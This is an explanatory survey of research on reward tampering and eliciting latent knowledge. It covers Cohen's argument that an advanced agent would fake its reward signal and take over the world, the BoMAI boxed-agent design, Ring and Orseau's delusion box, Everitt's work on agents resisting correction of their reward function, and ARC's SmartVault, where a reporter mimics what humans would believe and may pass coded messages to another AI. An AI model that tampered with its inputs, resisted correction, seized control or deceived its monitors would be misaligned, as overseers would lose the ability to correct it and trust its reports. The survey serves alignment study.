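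Simplicity can therefore protect the distal hypothesis only by discouraging the agent from running the test. Whether it does depends on how many future rewards the agent cares about. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns 0.5 per step, holding up the paper would earn 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is right, and running the test loses the agent one point of reward. If the proximal hypothesis has probability q and the agent cares about its next T rewards, the test is worth running when q × 0.5 × T is more than 1.

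An agent that cares about just five rewards will run the test only if q is above 40%, so a lead of one bit is enough to deter it. If it cares about a million rewards, it will run the test unless the lead is at least 19 bits. With a lead of 30 bits, it would have to care about more than two billion rewards to run the test. Designers could make the agent short-sighted, but it would then lose its ability to plan for the long term.

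### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen set out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Some course of action available to it would probably let it take over the world.
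6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test and adopt the proximal hypothesis. The last two make the result dangerous. Once the agent wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible, people are a threat because they may take the paper away or switch the computer off. Cohen thinks the agent's best plan would be to take over the world and devote all available resources to protecting the camera, even against unlikely threats such as a comet.

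The interviewer suggested that the agent could more easily alter the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen answered that this wouldn't be enough, because people could still shut the computer down the next day. The agent would need to control the people no matter which part of the chain its goal was about.

The third assumption, about simplicity, is weaker than it may look. The proximal hypothesis can be somewhat more complex than the alternative, as long as the two are close enough for the test to be worth running. In the case of the stone on the tray, by contrast, the camera was chosen because it had the shortest description.

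How much simpler one hypothesis is than the other depends on the agent's task. For a program that plays chess, Cohen thinks the distal hypothesis, that reward comes from winning, is far simpler. The proximal hypothesis has to include a planet, a computer on it and a program that scores the games, none of which the agent needs in order to play. It would also be hard to test by making chess moves. But an agent that does useful work in the world may already have detailed models of computers and cameras. Making one of them the source of reward then takes few extra bits, so the distal hypothesis's advantage shrinks as the agent's knowledge grows.

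One way to increase the lead would be to show the agent some tricks with paper during training and have an operator press a button to tell it that those rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that the proximal hypothesis could still fit this training if it became "the number the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button". That would make it slightly longer, while the distal hypothesis would stay the same length. He thought it worth finding out whether such measures could increase the lead enough that the agent wouldn't consider the proximal hypothesis at all. But the clause about the button covers every trick the operator marks, so it lengthens the proximal hypothesis only once, no matter how many examples the training includes.

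Cohen has also worked on an agent that keeps many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. If it keeps enough models, at least one will predict a low reward for any plan unlike what it has done before. So the agent would probably leave the paper alone, even though the proximal hypothesis is still among its models.

Some researchers, including Alex Turner, reject the assumption that a trained agent wants reward. Reward determines which behaviour becomes more common during training, but the trained system may never represent reward or care about it. Similarly, a breeder can breed the most obedient dogs from each litter without any of the dogs knowing about the breeding programme.

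Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, where a system can do well without working out what it is supposed to achieve. His reply concerns agents that face new tasks. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with only a few tries at each. To succeed, it has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. The agent could interfere with the physical equipment that delivers this observation. Similarly, a chatbot might learn to treat "perfect, that's great" as the sign of success, and could then try to obtain those words by means other than doing its task well. Cohen's argument requires only that the agent treat some observation as evidence of its goal, whatever we call that observation. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained language models come to aim at such signals.

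### A penalty on memory

In 2019, three years before the paper on the box, Cohen and two colleagues proposed a way to strengthen an agent's bias in the right direction. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) give the fullest account of the agent in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If anyone opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets zero reward for each remaining step. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.

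Such an agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed, so power over that world seems useless to it. But the computer stores those rewards in its memory, which someone could change later. BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that tampers with the stored number. This would look worthwhile to BoMAI if it believed that its reward is the number the computer has stored, rather than the number the operator gives. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both hypotheses fit BoMAI's past perfectly, just as the box and the camera agree until someone holds up a sheet of paper.

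Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what counts as simple. Each of BoMAI's models of the world is a program with two working memories. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. The other has a fixed number of cells and is the only one the program can use during an episode, when it predicts observations and rewards. Each cell in the fixed memory multiplies the model's starting probability by a number β between 0 and 1.

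*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), an earlier version of the work, argues that it takes more memory to model the room and the outside world than to model the room alone. A model that links this episode's reward to outside events must track those events during the episode, while a model that confines the reward to the room can treat the outside world as frozen and update it after the episode ends. If β is 1/1,024, each extra cell adds a penalty of 10 bits, so a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts 200 bits behind.

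In the case of the box, a test could eliminate any such lead. BoMAI is less likely to run one because it plans with only the most probable model, so it gives no weight to what it might learn about the others. When there is a lot to learn, a human mentor chooses the actions for a whole episode. This happens less and less often, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

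Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards of an episode do not depend on any outside events that result from the agent's actions in that episode. Their main safety theorem is that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The theorem relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any model that is accurate enough but not benign takes up more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment.

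Cohen and colleagues present what they call preliminary evidence for this. For each of ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged robot walk, they looked up the smallest neural network among those that did better than the median. The number of quantities needed to describe the task ranged from 2 to 24, and the width of the network's largest layer ranged from 8 to 1,600, with larger tasks generally needing wider networks. This evidence is only weakly relevant because the tasks are unrelated. A better test, which they suggest as a next step, would compare a room with a larger environment that contains it.

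The assumption also has to cover models that are not benign but correspond to nothing a person would recognise. A non-benign model that tracks the outside world plausibly takes more memory, but the argument about tracking two places at once gives no reason to expect these stranger models to be large.

Even if the assumption holds, the theorem does not determine which variable inside the room the agent values. The reward could depend on the quality of BoMAI's answers, the operator's opinion of them, or the keys the operator presses. All three hypotheses are benign, and the keys come closest to what the computer records. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues accept this because, if an agent was not trying to affect the outside world, people could keep adjusting it until it worked properly. But the guarantee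 applies only in the long run, and the agent requires far too much computation to build.

### The delusion box and a goal about the model

The sheet of paper is a simple case of a more general device. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lies between the world and an agent's sensors. At each step, the agent can write a small program that replaces what the world sends with anything the agent likes. They considered four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI:

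| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Does it keep using the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward in its input | Yes, it sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Getting inputs that meet its goal, as soon as possible | Yes, it writes those inputs itself |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes, it makes its input predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | What it learns about its environment | No |

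The reinforcement learner doesn't need to be sure the device exists to use it. Suppose it thinks the device exists with probability P, and that without using it the average reward would be r. Using it is worth at least P, since the reward is 1 if the device works. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if the device doesn't exist. The first figure is larger once P is above 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent starts using the device by the time it is two-thirds sure, and if it earns 0.9, by the time the agent is about 91% sure.

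The knowledge-seeker avoids the device because it can't learn anything from a program it wrote itself. But few people want an agent whose only goal is to learn. The other three agents define success by their inputs, so a false input satisfies them as well as a true one.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responded by defining success in terms of the agent's learned model of the world, and worked through a small example. The environment has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is flipped. The agent's two inputs show s and v but not r. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches r, and it can overwrite both inputs.

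Since r copies the last value of s, an agent with working inputs always gets r right. If it overwrites them, it has to work out r from old information while random changes in s accumulate. Under these rules, its guesses would be right about 94% of the time after 10 missed readings and about 66% after 100, and would approach 50%, which is chance. An agent that wants to match r therefore has a reason to leave its inputs intact. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model could work out r without looking, so it would neither gain nor lose by overwriting its inputs.

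The example works because the goal already refers to r. Hibbard described the target as "the environment variable that is not observed" in either input, and exactly one variable in the learned model fits. For the magic box, the designers might write "the number that the box displays". A good model would contain the display, the image in the camera and the digits the program extracts from that image, and all three have nearly always had the same value. The agent needs a way to determine which of them the phrase describes. Hibbard assumed that an algorithm for this exists and left its details aside. His method shows how an agent behaves once its goal is about the box, but it doesn't ensure that the goal will be.

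A short companion note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, grants that the method requires an accurate model, but points out that any agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair reply to worries about inaccurate models, but it doesn't help with the choice between the display and the camera, because a perfectly accurate model includes both.

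Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes another problem, which he calls corrupting the reward generator. If an agent's goal depends on what people value, the agent may find it easiest to change the people. He proposes that the agent judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that it would gain nothing by changing their values later.

### Changing the reward function or deceiving it

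The delusion box changes what the agent perceives, but an agent might also rewrite the program that turns perceptions into rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates these two problems. *Reward function tampering* changes the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that trains it. For example, a player of some versions of Super Mario can run arbitrary code from inside the game by making particular moves, so an agent might use this bug to rewrite how the game keeps score. *Input tampering* gives the program false information without changing it, for example by holding a sheet of paper in front of a camera.

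They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, the things that those decisions affect and the rewards that it tries to maximise, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. In the case of the magic box, the main path is:

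action → state of the world → display → camera image → reward

Another arrow runs straight from the action to the camera image, because the agent can hold up the paper. The camera image lies on a path to the reward, so the agent may have a reason to tamper with it. The diagram can't show that it does, since an arrow means only that one thing might affect another. But if no path led from the image to the reward, the agent would have no such reason, however capable it became. Everitt and colleagues use this to state which incentives each design removes, and say that Hibbard's paper showed only that his method works in specific cases.

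Their running example is a small grid containing one diamond and three rocks, which the agent can push around. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Without changing how reward is calculated, it can get at most 1 per step, by pushing in the diamond and keeping the rocks out. Suppose (this version and its figures are only an illustration) that the agent can change the reward program so that each rock adds 1 instead of subtracting 1. With all four objects in the goal area, it would then receive 4 per step. An ordinary reinforcement learner would change the program because 4 is more than 1.

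In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a design principle that avoids this, called current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The agent predicts the result of each plan and scores it with the reward function it has now, not the one it would have by then. Under the present function, a goal area with one diamond and three rocks is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent leaves the program alone and fetches the diamond. In the diagram, later versions of the reward function no longer lie on any path to what the agent is maximising.

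The same reasoning can make an agent resist correction. Suppose its present reward function wrongly rewards it for collecting rocks, and the designers plan to fix this. A future in which the agent stops collecting rocks is worse by the present function, so the agent may have a reason to prevent the fix. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such updates as a form of reward tampering too.

Scoring plans by the present reward function also doesn't protect against false inputs. If the function counts diamonds through a camera above the goal area, a photograph of four diamonds still scores 4. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering separately and show that the right combination of design principles removes the incentive to tamper with either the inputs or the reward function.

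To draw such a diagram, though, a designer has to know which part of the world is the diamond and which is the picture of it. An agent that learns its own model gets no such labels, and it acts on that model rather than the designer's diagram. Cohen and colleagues drew this lesson from BoMAI. In the diagram of their sealed room, no action can affect the outside world in time to change the episode's rewards. But BoMAI might still have learned a model in which its reward was the number stored in memory, so they also needed the penalty on memory.

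### Reward as evidence about value

The agents discussed so far try to maximise reward, or some function that stands in for it. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent both learns from reward and tries to get it. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a set of slides for a talk, that this conflates two roles, which are separate in people and other animals. On this view, the brain's reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which the slides call basic value, and the mind tries to obtain basic value, not the signals.

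Reward can be compared to the visual signals we use to judge distance. Light from an object produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away the object is. The estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, cheese produces a reward signal, which updates an animal's estimate of how valuable cheese is. A manufactured reward signal is then like an optical illusion. We can disregard it once we know where it comes from, and a rational agent would have no reason to produce one.

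De Font-Reaulx offers this as an improvement on two other views. If reward is just the brain's innate signal, then science and love matter only as ways of setting it off, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button. If reward is the achievement of goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem, nothing explains how they acquire those goals, since that also seems to require learning from some reward. Basic value doesn't have to correspond to anything in the world. Someone might devote their life to holiness, and that devotion could explain everything they did even if nothing were holy.

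In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines how much basic value each event has. The agent never observes θ, but it has a probability for each observation given each possible θ, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ. It then acts to maximize expected basic value.

Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent whose observations inform it about its goal, so the two sides agree that reward can be evidence. The difference appears when the agent holds up the paper. Suppose it is considering two possibilities for θ: that basic value is the number on the box, with the camera merely reporting it, or that basic value is the number the camera sees. Under both, the agent expects a reward of 1 when the camera sees a 1, so the test doesn't favour either. If the box started with a lead of 10 bits, the results are:

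| Agent | Chance that the camera's number is what counts, before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to maximise the reward it receives | About 1 in 1,000 | Nearly certain |
| Treats reward as evidence of value | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The agent in the second row can know exactly how its reward works and still care about the box. Suppose honest work earns it 0.5 whichever number counts, while tampering would bring the camera's number to 1 but let the number on the box fall to 0. It will tamper only if it thinks the camera's number is more likely to be the one that counts. If it thinks the box's number is even slightly more likely, it won't tamper, and it can keep that belief however many tests it runs.

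But if the agent starts out favouring the camera, no test will change that either. In the example of the stone on the tray, the description of the camera's reading was 21 bits shorter than the description of the count of bonds, which gives odds of about two million to one in favour of the camera. An agent that started with those odds would treat reward as evidence, reason perfectly about it, and still hold up the paper. Cohen and colleagues mean this when they write that an agent can never separate the message from what it refers to. Treating reward as evidence makes the agent's initial bias permanent, so it helps only if that bias is already right.

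According to De Font-Reaulx, the agent's beliefs converge on the true θ provided that its model is correct and its evidence does not systematically mislead it. If basic value were healthy eating but the signal tracked sugar, a simple learner would never discover the mismatch. People often can, and the slides give the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. We recognise an optical illusion in a similar way, by checking it against something else, such as a ruler. The calorie count provides this kind of check only for someone who already believes that calories matter more than sweetness, and an agent that has learned everything it knows about value from the camera may have no such belief to check the camera against.

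## The guarded diamond: reading the world or predicting the observer

To predict what a camera will show, a system has to keep track of whatever produces the image. Suppose a thief tapes a photograph of a diamond over the lens. If the system correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond, the photograph must have affected its calculations somewhere. People who could extract this information about the photograph could use it to check the camera.

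Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Latent knowledge is their term for facts that a model uses to make its predictions but does not show in its output.

### The SmartVault

Their example is a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the building has so many sensors and moving parts that they need an AI to run it. The AI's main component is a *predictor*, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the rest of the video. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence of actions whose predicted video this model rates highest.

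Many of these sequences will be too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that keeps a thief out may produce the same video as a plan that lets the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The AI then has no reason to prefer the plan that saves the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues thought more cameras would help but did not want to depend on them, because a capable enough AI might fool every camera and people would have to keep adding sensors. They looked instead for a way to extract the information the AI already had. A second network, the *reporter*, would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer was no, people could reject the plan without understanding how it would fool the cameras.

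Training the reporter requires questions with known answers. People can supply these when a weak AI runs the building, because its plans are simple and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still do so when a stronger AI makes plans nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

To find out what else a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend on which. Inference means using the values of some nodes to calculate probabilities for the others. Real neural networks are messier, but they wanted a training method that works whatever the predictor is like inside, so they rejected any method that failed in even one plausible case.

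The reporter they wanted is the *direct translator*, which works like this:

1. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the planned actions, and calculates probabilities for all its own nodes.
2. The translator takes the nodes that matter for the question and converts them into the value of a node in the human net.
3. It answers the question from that value.

For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The corresponding human node might have only three values: the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the matching value.

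The reporter they feared is the *human simulator*:

1. The predictor does its calculations as before and predicts the rest of the video.
2. The simulator takes only the video and the actions, and ignores the predictor's other nodes.
3. Using a copy of the human net, it works out what a person would believe after seeing that video and those actions.
4. It gives that person's answer.

In the training cases, people can tell what happened, so what a person would believe is true, and both reporters get every question right. If a thief steals the diamond and covers the camera so skilfully that nobody could notice, the translator will answer that the diamond is gone and the simulator that it is safe.

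The translator is the intended mapping, and the simulator is a proxy mapping, though more elaborate than a mapping to the camera's image. A reporter that answered yes whenever the video showed a diamond would fail in training as soon as somebody spotted the edge of a photograph in front of the camera. The simulator passes because it also reproduces the person's suspicions.

Any mistakes people make in training favour the simulator. If they overlook tampering in 10 cases out of 10,000, the simulator will match all 10,000 of their answers, while a perfect translator will match only 9,990. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because the problem remains without them.

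### Harder cases to train on

One remedy is *counterfactual data*, training examples designed to separate what we value from its usual proxy. A human operator could run the building, try to fool the people watching, and then give the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will find nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer.

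But the reporter could learn to imitate a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. It would do as well as the translator on every training case but still miss a trick based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

People could use AI assistants to learn such facts. Christiano and colleagues granted, for the sake of argument, that the assistants would be honest and do science well. Even so, training a network to predict something may take far less computing than training one that can explain it. They compared a program that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If explanation takes much more computing, the predictor will always contain information that people have not had time to learn, and a simulator of the best-informed people will lack it.

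A more speculative plan is to search for the world model that would let people make the best predictions, and have people adopt it. But that model might contain no node for "diamond", and people would then need to work out which of its nodes amount to a diamond. The reporter was supposed to solve that problem, which Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification, Arbital's name for the diamond maximiser's problem.

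### Where the simulator becomes shorter

If more data cannot separate the two reporters, the training method must favour the translator in some other way. Christiano and colleagues considered five penalties, each of which adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. When two reporters answer the training questions equally well, training selects the one with the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity is the obvious candidate for favoring the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain the whole human model, because a person's answer to even one question may draw on anything they believe. The translator only needs to locate a few human concepts in the predictor. It can leave out how those concepts are related, since the predictor has already computed what will happen.

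The simulator's length depends only on the human model, but the translator's depends on how far the predictor's ontology is from ours. If the predictor tracks solid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it tracks molecules, atoms or fields, the translator needs more and more steps to get from the predictor's nodes to "diamond", with no obvious limit on its length.

The following figures are invented to show when the translator becomes longer than the simulator. Suppose the simulator needs 26,000 bits to describe the human model, 3,000 for the method of inference and 1,000 to find the video and the actions in the predictor. Its total length is then 30,000 bits for any predictor. The translator covers the five concepts needed for questions about the diamond. Each concept takes 500 bits, plus 1,500 bits for every layer of description between it and the predictor's nodes. With d layers, the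 translator's length is 5 × (500 + 1,500d), or 2,500 + 7,500d bits.

| What the predictor's nodes describe | Layers | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 1 | 10,000 bits | 30,000 bits |
| Molecules | 2 | 17,500 bits | 30,000 bits |
| Atoms | 3 | 25,000 bits | 30,000 bits |
| Fields | 4 | 32,500 bits | 30,000 bits |

The two lengths are equal at about 3.7 layers, so a complexity penalty selects the translator if the predictor models the world as atoms and the simulator if the predictor models it as fields. Here the intended mapping grows while the proxy's length stays fixed, which is the reverse of Dretske's kangaroo rat example, where the description of the stimuli grew and the description of the snake stayed the same.

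Christiano and colleagues suggested training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. Answering "Is the diamond in the room?" might need only two concepts. The translator would then take 1,000 + 3,000d bits and stay shorter than the simulator up to nine layers, whereas a translator covering 50 concepts would already take 100,000 bits at one layer. Limiting the questions a reporter must answer greatly delays the point at which the simulator becomes shorter, but does not remove it if the translator keeps growing with each layer.

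Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that physics cannot have an endless series of layers. They were more worried about a predictor with categories that are neither finer nor coarser versions of ours, and that people might not recognise as concepts at all.

### Time, order and consistency

Penalising computation time might work where penalising length fails. The simulator has to reason through the human net to answer a single question, while the translator may only need to look up a result that the predictor has already calculated. But with a predictor of 10 trillion nodes, even the lookup could take a long time. If reasoning in the human net takes a fixed amount of time, the penalty will again favour the simulator once the predictor is large enough.

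Penalizing computation time is more promising than penalizing length, because some reasoning is extremely hard to compute. A person shown an encrypted message, for instance, could in principle work out the text, but that might take more computing than anyone has. A simulator that had to solve such problems would be very slow. But the translator probably couldn't decrypt the message either, so this example gives it no advantage. The penalty would work if the training questions were hard to answer by human reasoning from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's own results. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that somebody might construct such questions.

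Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor calculates things. The predicted video comes last, and the simulator needs it to answer, whereas the translator can read the nodes for the diamond earlier. The penalty counts all the computation that goes into the nodes the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has calculated whether the screen will rip.

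This can go wrong if what a person will believe is settled before the truth is. Suppose that, in the predictor's calculation, a robber tampers with the camera at step 100 in a way nobody could ever notice, then takes the diamond at step 500. The video ends at step 900. The translator can answer at step 500, and an ordinary simulator at step 900. But a third reporter might answer "safe" as soon as it could show either that the diamond will stay or that a person will believe it stayed. It would answer at step 100 and be wrong. If this shortcut ever saved time in training, training could select it.

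Christiano and colleagues then tried a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works well with. A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might tell whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, but that check would produce nonsense on a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that stores them in the same way and receives a larger penalty.

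A simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and answering nonsensically if it is connected to any other. The description makes the simulator longer, but perhaps not by much, because a model of physics can have an enormous number of nodes that all obey a few short laws. In the invented example, if the laws governing the fields took 1,000 bits, the modified simulator would take 31,000 bits, still less than the translator's 32,500. If describing the predictor took more than 2,500 bits, the translator would be shorter. Most real predictors seem to be much longer than their reporters, which is why Christiano and colleagues thought this approach had significant promise.

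The last of the five penalties compares a reporter's answers across different cases. Two plans might be almost identical, except that a corner of the fake screen is visible in one of them. A reporter that describes tampering only in that case looks suspiciously like a simulator. More generally, its answers could fit together as one person's beliefs but not as facts about one world. Checking for this makes simulation harder, because the simulator can no longer treat each case separately and may not have information about which other cases people will compare.

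The remaining danger is a reporter that picks its answers to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a consistent set of false answers always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. The difficulty of finding such answers depends mostly on how people check them, so it might not increase as the predictor gets more complicated. If the predictor is complicated enough, deceiving the checkers could then be easier than translating. They described this argument as far from conclusive, and thought that some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

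### The reporter that guesses

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

Several people suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. If the videos are identical, a simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or stolen, so this reward should favour a translator, whose answers would differ.

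But a reporter can produce variety by guessing. Suppose a person who saw the video would be 90% sure the diamond was safe. The reporter could use some digits of the predictor's state as a random number, answering "safe" nine times in ten and "stolen" otherwise. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state and always be compatible with the video, but they would not depend on where the diamond was. Using the state as a source of random numbers takes very little work, so whenever the simulator is much simpler than the translator, this reporter is also much simpler than the translator.

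A reporter could also earn its reward by being useful to another AI, such as one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's state from the reporter's answers. Random guesses would not help that AI much, but the reporter could communicate with it in code, for instance by choosing between different phrasings of the same answer. Limiting these choices makes a code harder to construct, but the reporter still has some freedom wherever people do not know the true answer, including about whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

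Sam Marks, one of the winners, proposed penalising sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then on later attempts in half a second and a quarter of a second, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The world barely differs between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, so the translator's answers barely differ either, while the simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". But applying the penalty requires measuring how much the world has changed, and the natural measure is how much the predictor's state has changed. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change to its state but may represent a huge change in the world. The translator's answers would then jump too, and it would also be penalised.

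Others suggested growing the predictor gradually and penalizing the reporter only for what it changes at each stage. With the invented figures, each new layer adds 7,500 bits to the translator, while switching to the simulator takes 30,000, so training would keep the translator at every stage, even past the crossover. This fails if the predictor adopts an entirely different way of modelling the world. The Alignment Research Center gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A predictor can work cell by cell, or it can track patterns called gliders that move across the grid, and there may be no intermediate method. A new method needs a new translator all at once, so if that takes 32,500 bits, the simulator again requires fewer bits.

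### Is there a limit to the translator's length?

Abram Demski, another of the winners, thought success depended on whether the translator's complexity had a limit. Any training method searches only among reporters up to some level of complexity, so if the translator can be arbitrarily complex, no method is guaranteed to find it. Demski therefore looked for a definition of knowledge that would limit the translator's complexity.

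Someone who owns an encrypted book about a sorting method does not know the method in any useful sense, even though the book contains it. In Demski's definition, a predictor knows the answer to a question at level L if some program can extract the answer from a record of the predictor's calculations, and the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time is less than L. A 40-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 40 + 10 = 50, with the logarithm in base 2. A program that decrypted the book would need so many steps that it would score far higher.

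Christiano replied that the translator could be very long, but probably not compared with the predictor. If a fact counts as part of the predictor's knowledge only when the predictor uses it to predict better, then the predictor already contains the relevant calculation. The translator's length is then at most the predictor's length plus an amount that depends on the human model.

This reply leaves out some facts that people care about. A predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the walls without ever calculating whether the diamond is inside the walls, so the translator would have to calculate that itself. A screen covering the camera creates a worse difficulty. What happens behind the screen no longer affects the video, so working it out would not improve the predictions of a predictor trained only on video. A perfect translator could still alert people to the screen,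 but it might have no information about the diamond.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made an argument that holds even if there is a limit on the translator's length. In his argument, training starts with preferences among reporters and then eliminates any reporter that answers the training questions wrongly. The translator and the simulator both survive, so the starting preferences decide between them. If those preferences don't depend on the predictor, they will favor the simulator when the predictor is complicated enough. In the invented example, a fixed preference for shorter reporters works for atoms but fails for fields, even if no translator exceeds 32,500 bits. A method that works in every case therefore has to depend on how the particular predictor works.

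The worst case may not arise in practice. A predictor's ontology might be close to ours, for example because the two share enough natural latents. Science might also require few more resources than training a predictor, in which case people could keep up with what the predictor learns.

### How far apart the ontologies are

Recent evidence bears on the first possibility. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that neural networks are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) describes a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata found that the neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to snail shells, and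 concluded that it detects pointed things.

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. The estimate, made with newer AI tools, is now that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes a figure of about 90% for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but warns that it is not directly comparable with the 1.7%.

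If most of a predictor's nodes stand for things that people can name, the translator may be short. But even if a single neuron represents pointed things, representing "the diamond is in the vault" might take thousands of neurons together. Neel Nanda, who works on interpreting networks at Google DeepMind, worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does and miss what it does in combination with others.

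A language model may also make the simulator shorter. In the invented example, 29,000 of the simulator's 30,000 bits describe what people believe and how they reason. A predictor trained on large amounts of human writing has probably learned much of this already. The simulator could then use the predictor's model of people, and would replace those 29,000 bits with only enough to find that model. If that took 2,000 bits, the simulator would be 3,000 bits long, which is shorter than the translator in every row of the table. So the translator may not be the simpler reporter even when the ontologies match closely.

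This matters for linear probes, the simplest tool for reading a network. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) explains them with a network of three neurons. A researcher runs many texts about cats through the network and averages each neuron's activity, getting, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction, and new activity in the same direction suggests that the network is representing cats.

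A probe is much too simple to simulate a person from scratch. But if the network already represents what people would notice, a probe trained on tampering that people noticed may learn to detect what they would notice instead of the tampering itself. To find out which it has learned, researchers need cases of hidden tampering with known answers, and they have since built benchmarks for measurement tampering that supply them.

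### Turning a network's activity into words

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved from working on reporters to the more basic question of how to explain what a network does. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the aim of estimating a network's average output from its internal structure. The usual method, running the network on many random inputs, tends to miss rare failures. If a network fails disastrously on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have only about one chance in 1,000 of including a failure.

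Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes how this might lead to safer systems. Researchers would watch a network during training to detect structure as it forms, use that structure to predict the network's behaviour more accurately, and then estimate how likely the network is to fail catastrophically.

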